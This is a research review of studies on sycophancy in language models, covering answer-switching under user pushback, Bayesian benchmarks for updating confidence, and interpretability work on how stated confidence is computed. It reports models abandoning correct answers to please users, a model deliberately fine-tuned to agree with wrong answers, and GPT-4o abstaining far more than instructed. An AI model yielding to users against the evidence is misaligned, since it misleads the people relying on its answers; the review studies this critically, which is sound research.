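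The study measures whether the tutor gives way, not how confident it is, but it identifies a problem for any test of hedges. A hedge such as "That's a reasonable way to think about it, though some would disagree" could express real uncertainty or spare a student's feelings, and a judge who sees only the text may not be able to tell which.

#### A plain assertion often works best

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, compared five kinds of pressure on models that reason about images, such as clock faces, medical slides and mathematical figures. They kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. The table shows how often each model switched to the user's wrong answer when the pressure came after the model had answered.

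| Model | Plain assertion | User believes it | User is convinced | Authority | Others agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 68% | 37% | 24% | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 55% | 42% | 43% | 56% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 19% | 9% | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 58% | 48% | 42% | 57% | 67% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 | 31% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 11% |

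Simply asserting the wrong answer was the most effective kind of pressure on every model except Mistral Small 4. Users who stressed how convinced they were had comparatively little success. When Islam and colleagues reworded the messages in a smaller test, plain assertion was still the most effective, but the order of the weaker kinds of pressure was not reliable.

The results also show why PARROT's figures may not carry over to pushback. Grok 4.2 followed the false claim 37% of the time when it came with the question, but 11% when it came after an answer, as in the table. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 40% and 51%. Having already answered seems to protect some models but not others.

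Islam and colleagues call the second setting "multi-turn", but the user applies pressure only once. For repeated pressure, they cite earlier work by Jiseung Hong and colleagues, who found that 17 text models conformed more and more as the pressure continued.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) hypothesises that the kind of pressure matters less than the task and the model family. The table is broadly consistent with this for models, since averages range from 11% to 54% across models and from 24% to 52% across the five kinds of pressure.

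#### Newer models, and whether their confidence moves

In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on computer-generated scenes with exactly known answers. The share of correct answers that models changed was 6 to 73 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when users made false assertions than in a control conversation without any claim. By contrast, adding visual noise to the images lowered accuracy by at most 6 points.

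Firm models did not always judge well when to change an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest correct answers, but it also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Grok 4.6 was almost as firm and corrected considerably more wrong answers.

Jawaid and colleagues also measured stated confidence in a separate test, where the pressure came from other models' answers, and found that it moved by at most 0.079 after the second turn. In the same kind of test, all ten models capitulated more to three invented peers who all agreed than to real peers' answers. If stated confidence is this steady while answers change, it gives users little warning that a model has changed its answer under pressure.

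Hedging phrases might give users more warning than numerical confidence estimates. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) reports that Qwen and Gemma models used more hedging phrases immediately after changing an opinion than in other turns. The study counted phrases from a fixed list, so it can't show whether the hedges matched the models' internal confidence.

### Confidence-trained models under pushback

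No published experiment appears to have trained a model to state its confidence and then had users push back, which would provide the most direct evidence. Several studies come close, but each leaves out a necessary part.

Some researchers train models to resist pressure. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards a model for keeping correct answers when challenged. It uses a measure of uncertainty to collect the training examples, but it aims to improve the model's answers rather than its statements of confidence.

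*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers and then tested for calibration. Despite the title, expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, so this is weak evidence that sycophancy and calibration are independent.

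A third approach uses the model's stated confidence to guard against pushback and requires no training. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), the model writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. It then keeps the answer, checks it, asks for more information or corrects it, depending on that confidence and on how detailed the reply is. The reply can't influence the confidence already recorded, but the method's success is limited by how accurate that confidence is.

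The training objectives give little basis for predicting the missing result. Conversations containing an objection are a new format for a model trained with RLCR, and the reward does not determine whether the model learns to base its confidence on the question or on its own answer. If a model swapped a correct answer for a wrong one after pushback, it would give the same confidence number if it based that number on the question, but should give a lower one if it based it on its current answer.

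An experiment could distinguish them by comparing one model before and after RLCR. As in Tran's design, the first answers would stay fixed, and the user would ask again, object without offering an alternative, or supply either the correct answer or a wrong one. The researchers would need to record accuracy and internal confidence as well as stated confidence, because the training might also change how often the model gives in to the user.

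Developers could also apply the RLCR reward to the answer the model gives after a user objects. The model would then learn to state confidence that is calibrated to the simulated users in training. If those users were right half the time, and the model learned to state 50% whenever it adopted their answer, it would be calibrated with them. With real users who were right only 20% of the time, 50% would be 30 points too high.

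## Experiments that separate sycophancy from reasonable updating

An unsure model should give some weight to a user's view, but pushback experiments often treat any loss of confidence in a correct answer as a failure. A fair test needs a standard for how much the model should adjust its confidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, provides one.

### How far confidence should fall

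Suppose a model is 60% confident in its answers and right 60% of the time. The user objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Of 100 such answers, 60 are right and draw 18 objections, while 40 are wrong and draw 32. Only 18 of the 50 disputed answers are right, so the model's confidence should fall to 36% when it hears an objection. In general, if p is the confidence beforehand:

confidence after an objection = p × P(objection if right) / [p × P(objection if right) + (1 − p) × P(objection if wrong)]

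The table applies this to the same user and to an uninformative user who objects to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

| Confidence before | Informative user objects | Informative user accepts | Uninformative user objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 84% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 93% | 80% |
| 95% | 88% | 99% | 95% |

A drop in confidence from 60% to 15% would be an overreaction. It would be justified only if the user objected to wrong answers about 8.5 times as often as to right ones, and this user does so only 2.7 times as often. Dropping to 36% would also be a mistake if the user's objections were uninformative, as would staying at 60% if they were informative.

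A model that becomes less confident in its answer should sometimes still keep it. If its confidence falls to 36% on a yes-or-no question, it should switch, because the other answer now has 64%. On an open question, many alternatives may share that 64%, so the original answer may still be the most likely.

A model usually can't tell how reliable a user is. Scripted experiments make this harder, because the simulated user usually objects to every answer, so the objections carry no information about whether an answer is correct, and the model can't tell that either. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that one should judge an update by the support it had at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, a model can reasonably lose confidence in a correct answer, even though its calibration in the experiment gets worse.

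How much a model should defer also depends on its own ability. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that no rule based only on the source of advice was optimal for any of nine models.

### Early work on user suggestions

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024), an early study of calibration under user influence, varied how reliable the users were. Ordinary chat models received a suggested answer, sometimes with the user's confidence given as 20% or 80%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in predicting how conversations would end fell by 45 percentage points when every suggestion was wrong and rose by 31 when every suggestion was right.

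Brier scores on this task nevertheless improved, even when all the suggestions were wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers refitted the formula that converts the model's raw confidence into a probability at each level of user accuracy, and a good (low) Brier score is easy to get when most answers are wrong. If 80% of answers are wrong, stating 20% every time gives a score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% when half are wrong.

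Their proposed correction, SyRoUP, adds the user's behaviour to that formula, including whether the user made a suggestion and how sure they claimed to be. On question answering, when the user's suggestion was correct, the corrected confidence explained 13% of the variation in correctness, compared with 2% for the ordinary formula. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 7.3% and 6.5%. A developer would have to refit the correction for users who were more or less reliable than the simulated ones.

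### Advice with a stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, told the model how accurate its adviser was, which made it possible to calculate the ideal response. Their main results come from Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary chat model. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers recorded its token probability for that choice, rescaled to match its accuracy.
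2. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx".
3. The same prompt described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser, which did not exist, agreed, disagreed or gave no answer.
4. The model made a final choice. The researchers again measured its confidence in the *original* option, even if it had switched.

Hiding the first answer works because the model has no record of it outside the prompt. The table shows how far the final confidence in the original option was from the Bayesian ideal. Positive values mean the confidence was too high.

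| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. This bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33%) as when it was hidden (31%).

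With the first answer hidden, opposing advice changed confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average, and supporting advice by only 1.10 times. With two options, an ideal observer should switch only if its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. For advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, Gemma switched more often than not when its confidence was below 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively. Advice that is right half the time is uninformative when there are two options, yet Gemma still deferred to it.

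Ordinary pushback most resembles the bottom right cell of the table, where the model can see its answer and someone disagrees. The two biases largely cancelled out there, so a user would see slight stubbornness on average. The model changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden, and ended up 9 points too confident in its original choice. Kumaran and colleagues still find an overreaction by a factor of 2.0 in this condition, but only after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer.

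GPT-4o also showed both biases. But these tests measured internal confidence and used another model as the adviser, so stated confidence might respond differently to a human user. The ideal observer also treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's, although both had learned from the same dataset, according to the prompt.

### The user compared with other sources

Real users have no stated accuracy, so *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of a third party's. The models gave a probability for an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal or people judging an action moral. The prompt contained either no opinion, a named third party's prediction that the outcome would occur, or the same prediction from the user.

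Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from one condition to the next. The last column shows how far the user-specific effect would move a probability that starts at 50%.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Making it the user's opinion | User-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 50% → 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 50% → 65% |
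| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 50% → 59% |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 | 50% → 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 50% → 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 50% → 52% |

About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's 0.40 shift also occurred when the opinion came from someone other than the user. Without this third-party condition, the whole shift would have looked like sycophancy. The comparison assumes that a user and a stranger deserve equal trust, which may be wrong if the user knows the situation firsthand.

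The normative measure tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues asked each model how likely an outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence, and compared this with the probability it did state. The measure is how much the root mean squared error between the two grows when someone's opinion is added.

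The models were inconsistent even without an opinion, with gaps of 0.20 to 0.45. Adding the user's opinion changed these gaps by between −0.03 and +0.06. The error tended to grow when a model had already overshot the Bayesian figure and shrink when it had undershot. This pattern follows almost automatically, since raising an estimate moves it further from a lower target and, at first, closer to a higher one. The Bayesian figure also leaves out the user's opinion, so any weight the model gives that opinion can count as an error, even if the weight is deserved.

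Atwell and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to state probabilities that fit Bayes' rule. It is one of the few models in this area trained to state probabilities at all. Supervised training cut the user-specific effect from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total shift fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. The model had mostly learned to treat users and third parties alike. Its training prompts included user opinions, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary confidence training would protect a model against them.

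#### Newer models and the cost of resistance

Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, with false claims from different sources. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is evidence that the models don't agree simply to please the user. The results cover only the models' answers, so they show that the models respond to reliability in the right direction but not whether their confidence changes by the right amount.

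A low rate of yielding to users can reflect good judgement, but it can also mean that a model resists good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%.

Training against sycophancy can also make a model worse at correcting its wrong answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the share of correct answers it gave up fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given a reference note fell by 54 points. Training for both keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones reduced the trade-off but did not always remove it.

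Before this training, all four models corrected fewer errors when the user presented the note's content as a personal view. Qwen3-8B's correction rate fell from 54% to 40%. Models can thus give a user's unsupported opinion more weight than a stranger's, but give evidence less weight when the user restates it.

#### Support expressed in ordinary language

Few of these experiments measure hedges. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) do so in *Pander Score*, where language models judge how strongly a user's message and the reply each support a claim. They screened the messages to exclude new evidence. A score of 0 means the reply's support doesn't change with the user's, and 100 means it moves as far as the user's in log-odds. In conversation, current flagship models scored between about 0 (Claude Fable 5) and 28 (GLM-5.2). At 28, if the user's support rose from 50% to 90%, the reply's would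 rise from 50% to about 65%.

When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between 17 and 70. The exact values depend on the prompts, since every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. The study also did not measure internal confidence, so it can't show whether a model became less certain or only softened its wording.

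### Yielding when repeated samples agree

If models update reasonably, they should yield more often when they are less sure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It's Not Always Sycophancy* with seven chat models, including GPT-5.4. They sampled each model 50 or 100 times per question and calculated the entropy of its answers. They then had the model choose among four options, offered a new wrong option, and asked whether it would keep its answer or switch. The table shows the average switching rate.

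| Questions | All | Samples all agreed | Samples differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The difference was large for some models and negligible for others. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of economics questions when its samples agreed and on 77% when they differed. GPT-5.4's rates on diagnosis questions were 17% and 18%.

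Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model changes an answer it gave in every sample, because they take the unanimity to mean the model was absolutely certain. They conclude that existing tests overestimate sycophancy by ignoring uncertainty, but even by their definition, excluding the uncertain questions lowers the average rate by only two or three points.

The definition is doubtful because unanimous samples need not mean an answer is likely to be correct. Gemma 3 27B gave unanimous answers on about 90% of questions. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of only 21.8% for MedGemma 27B, a medical relative of Gemma, on text questions from the same medical benchmark. Most of Gemma's unanimous medical answers were therefore probably wrong. A model that accounted for this record would have good reason to consider a new option.

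Other models also repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding by Ding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed.

To match Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the latitude questions, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide its log-odds by 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 99% into 80%. If a model gave an answer a raw probability of 99%, 100 samples would still all be identical more than a third of the time.

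The design may have a further mismatch. Guo and colleagues describe the entropy as covering all ten of a question's original options, although some of their results suggest that they used the shorter lists. If it did cover all ten, and a model always chose the same wrong option, that option would be missing from the four-option version two-thirds of the time. The model's first answer would then be one it had never given before, so switching away from it would be weak evidence of sycophancy.

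The comparison between unanimous and divided samples still shows that many models yield more readily when their answers vary, but it can't separate unreasonable yielding from reasonable updating. Neither can the finding that models switched more often when an "attending physician" or a panel of economists suggested the new option. Guo and colleagues treat this as a vulnerability, but a Bayesian would also give an expert's suggestion more weight.

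### Fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic

If sycophancy damages a model's confidence as well as its answers, training a model to be sycophantic should worsen its calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested this in the Qwen3-8B experiment described in the previous section. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, earned 0.2 for a neutral reply and lost 1 for contradicting the planted answer, with a bonus for words such as "definitely". A control model learned correct trivia answers instead.

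On 1,000 exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophancy-trained model. The 95% intervals for the original model (0.075–0.126) and the sycophancy-trained model (0.082–0.135) largely overlap. Randomly shuffling results between those two models produced a difference at least as large in 38% of trials (p = 0.38), so the data don't establish the collapse described in the paper's title.

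However, after a standard correction fitted on 200 of the questions, the sycophancy-trained model had a lower ECE than the original model (0.042 against 0.060), though slightly higher than the control's 0.037.

The experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration either. Detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, by the paper's estimate. It is also unclear how sycophantic the model became. The reward depended on particular words, so a reply that named the planted answer only to reject it could still earn a full point if it avoided nine listed phrases such as "wrong" or "actually". The test also measured token probabilities on plain exam questions with no user present. A model could be well calibrated on those questions and still state the wrong confidence when someone disagreed.

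### Controls for a fair test

None of these experiments fully tests hedging under pressure. A complete test would first measure how often the model's answers are right at each level of confidence, since agreement among samples is not a measure of accuracy. It would then vary the user's reliability, either stating it or showing the model the user's record. With the informative user from the opening example, confidence of 60% should fall to 36% after an objection and rise to 84% after acceptance. With a user no better than chance, it should stay at 60% in both cases. A model that hedges whenever someone contradicts it would lose confidence after an objection from either user.

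To isolate the effect of the objection, the researchers would also need conversations in which the user just asks again, and others in which the same objection comes from a third party. The first answer should be equally visible to the model in all of them, because seeing it can by itself raise the model's confidence. After the objection, the model should state its confidence in its original answer, even if it has switched to another. Otherwise, "60%" before and "70%" after may refer to different answers, in which case the difference isn't an update.

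Experiments on hedging need one more control, because a model can say "you may well be right" just to be polite. Researchers could have the model write its final answer once for the user and once for another reader, as in the private-grader test, and compare both versions with its internal confidence. If the hedge appears only in the user's version while internal confidence stays the same, the model was probably being polite.

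## Experiments on model internals: what stated confidence tracks

Tests of a model's output can show that its stated confidence changes when a user objects, but not how the model computed the new number. Researchers can study that computation in open-weight models by reading and changing their hidden states. The models in this section are ordinary chat models or pretrained models without confidence training.

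A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes a hidden state (a list of thousands of numbers) for every token. A token's hidden state can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers can tell what information was available at each point.

A probe is a simple formula, usually a regression, that predicts some quantity from a hidden state. For example, researchers might record a model's hidden states for 3,000 questions, note which questions it answered correctly, and fit a probe to predict correctness. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the hidden state along that direction raises the prediction.

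A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but the model may not use it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's stated confidence from the hidden state at one token, but changing that hidden state had no effect on the confidence. A probe may also track something other than its intended target. For example, the score from Tran's correctness probe rose on wrong answers that the model had merely repeated.

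Researchers have to intervene on a model's hidden states to find out whether they affect its output. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states as the model runs, and patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. If the output changes, but a similar intervention at a neighbouring token has no effect, the hidden state was part of the cause.

### Where the number comes from

A model could compute its confidence only when asked, or it could compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and a request to choose one of ten confidence categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". The newline comes before the request, so the hidden state at the newline can't depend on the request.

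The steering direction was the average hidden state from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" minus the average from 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction isn't just the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the newline raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect in layers 21–25 of 62. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30–35, later than at the newline, which suggests that the model stores a confidence signal at the newline and retrieves it at the colon.

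Patching gave a similar result. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the newline's original hidden state, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none.

The newline might hold a copy of the answer, which the model evaluates later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's hidden state with one from a different question, leaving the question and answer in the prompt unchanged. A hidden state from a low-confidence question lowered the model's confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised confidence. These shifts exceeded the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence. If the newline held only a copy of the answer, the other question's confidence should not have mattered.

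However, the swap doesn't rule out surface cues. If the newline records that an answer contains a famous name, and the model rates such answers highly, transplanting that record would also raise the model's confidence, even though a famous name is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The researchers also blocked the flow of information between specific tokens. With a shorter prompt, blocking the flow from the newline to the final colon changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token. Blocking the flow from the question and answer to the colon had no more effect than the control, so the model does not seem to evaluate the answer afresh at the colon.

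The answer also affects the rating through routes other than the newline. In the longer prompt, stopping all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70% of the ratings, and letting only the newline read it reduced this to 40%. The partial recovery in the patching and blocking experiments supports the view that stored confidence is one important mechanism among several. Kumaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is the dominant one.

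They also describe the judgement as automatic, but the experiments show only that confidence forms before the model is explicitly asked for it, not that it forms whenever a model answers a question in ordinary conversation. The prompt opens with a statement that the model will see a question and an answer it gave earlier, which hints that an evaluation may follow.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5 7B, with weaker steering effects, and partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, patching the newline restored confidence, but replacing the newline's hidden state with an average did not disrupt it. Magistral's written reasoning also contained information about confidence, especially near the end, so the model probably had other sources for it.

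A persona instruction to sound certain could change the signal at the newline, and with it the model's judgement of its answer. Or it could act only at the colon, changing how the model expresses the same judgement. Kumaran and colleagues did not test personas or small changes in wording, so we don't know which stage these affect. We also don't know which stage remarks such as praise and criticism affect.

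### More than token probabilities

Stated confidence seems to be more than a summary of token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict it from six measures of those probabilities, including the average across the answer and the probability of its least likely token. Together, the six measures explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The newline's hidden states explained a further 38%.

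They interpret this as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But even with the extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). At least some of that information must therefore concern something other than whether the answer is right.

Stated confidence may partly reflect the prompt. The researchers collected ratings of the same answers under two prompts, one with the confidence instructions at the start and one with them at the end. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so each explained only about 40% of the variation in the other.

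### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated. One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. Their main probe results come from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

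The accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy. The model's hidden states therefore contained useful information about its chance of success even when nobody had asked about confidence.

Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that poor calibration is a "readout failure", meaning the model has the information but does not use it when it states a number.

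The low cosine is weak evidence by itself that the two signals are separate, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two such directions can also give correlated readings if the hidden states tend to vary along both at once. Miao and Ungar therefore compared a set of several accuracy directions with a set of several confidence directions. The strongest correlation between the two sets was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers and never exceeded 0.40. Removing ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power. The two signals seem largely separate, at least in this model.

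However, the accuracy probe reads the hidden state before the model starts its answer, so it can estimate how hard a question is for the model but not whether a particular answer is right. The early training labels had the same problem because they reflected the type of question rather than the individual answer.

The reported experiments steer the model only along a confidence direction. Steering it along the accuracy direction and checking whether its stated confidence changed would test the readout failure directly.

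#### Answering and rating together

Miao and Ungar also compared a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating with a joint prompt that asked for a rating and a solution. Here they defined the directions for confidence and accuracy by subtracting average hidden states, as in steering. With the rating-only prompt, the two directions became weakly aligned in later layers, with a cosine of up to 0.26. With the joint prompt, they opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

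They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem disrupts the model's judgement of its own ability. That explanation doesn't fit the procedure, because the joint prompt told the model to give its rating first, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to solve the problem seems instead to have changed how the model prepared its rating, which is still a substantial effect.

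#### Steering confidence towards accuracy

Steering along the confidence direction changes the model's stated confidence. On mathematics problems, it moved the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A direction derived from mathematics also moved this model's confidence on trivia, from 24% down to 6% or up to 77%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same test moved confidence only from 59% down to 53% or up to 64%.

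To build the direction, Miao and Ungar varied the model's confidence with 11 versions of the prompt. In one, they told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities and should give most problems a confidence score below 20. The direction may therefore partly represent how confident the model was told to be, which would help explain why it has little to do with accuracy.

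They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards that target. The table shows ECE on mathematics problems.

| Model | Original stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The improvement is large, but the probe estimates the accuracy, and steering makes the model state that estimate. A developer could show users the probe's number directly. The figures also compare averages over 50 ratings and 50 solutions per question, so a single steered rating would probably be less accurate.

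### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence might track whether a model will commit to an answer better than whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in eight models. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which meant a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain. The earlier prompts didn't mention this choice.

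Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence predicted the decision to commit and the correctness of the answer. On average, AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision to commit. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. In the four models without written reasoning, they also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. That advantage was less consistent in reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

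A well-calibrated confidence estimate could produce the same gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it abstains, with an AUROC of 1. But three in ten of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness has to be lower.

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to stand behind the answer.

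This control doesn't rule out a sincere but inaccurate self-assessment. Suppose a model wrongly judges a correct answer to be doubtful, states 40% confidence, and later abstains because of the same misjudgement. That misjudgement predicts whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

The difference between the two outcomes was even larger in the hidden states. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the option to abstain. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. At the end of the question, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of this signal appeared with the answer.

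The contrast between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that a model's decision depends on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Even a model that assessed itself as well as it could would predict its own behaviour better than it predicted whether its answers were correct.

#### Evidence that confidence affects decisions

Steering experiments show that these signals affect the decision to abstain, rather than only correlating with it. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already abstained only about 15% of the time.

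In an earlier experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*). The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and on 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. As the model answered more questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

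This direction came from token probabilities, not stated confidence. It was the difference between questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions on which the preference was weak. Part of the effect may therefore come from pushing the model directly towards or away from the abstain option. But in all four models tested, stated confidence also predicted abstention independently of token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at identifying correct answers.

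A model may still not act on its confidence as a developer asks. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. According to the researchers' fitted model, GPT-4o would abstain half the time at a threshold of only 46% when its calibrated token probability was 80%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

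### Components that inflate confidence

Many chat models state high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the model responsible, using 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They proceeded as follows:

1. Collect the model's wrong answers and its stated confidence in each.
2. Replace each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, leaving the rest unchanged.
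3. Keep the cases in which this replacement sharply *lowered* the model's confidence.
4. Trace which components inside the model account for the difference.

The method uses only cases in which the model is more confident in its own mistake than in the truth, so it may miss other causes of overconfidence.

Within these cases, fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the signal, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most influential components on PopQA were also among the top ten on both other datasets, so the mechanism doesn't seem specific to one kind of question.

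Zhao and colleagues then changed the top ten components while the model rated all its answers, including the correct ones. They either steered these components away from overconfidence or replaced the components' output with an average. The table shows some results on PopQA.

| Model | Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Steering | 0.111 | 0.130 |
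| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Steering | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Replaced with average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

For an overconfident model, lowering every rating would also improve both measures. In the last two rows, replacing the components gave Llama a lower ECE than steering but a worse Brier score, as one would expect if the replacement also removed useful differences between answers.

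The gains were smaller on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the best interventions reduced ECE by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama. Qwen2.5 7B had similarly placed components, and steering them reduced its ECE on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.07.

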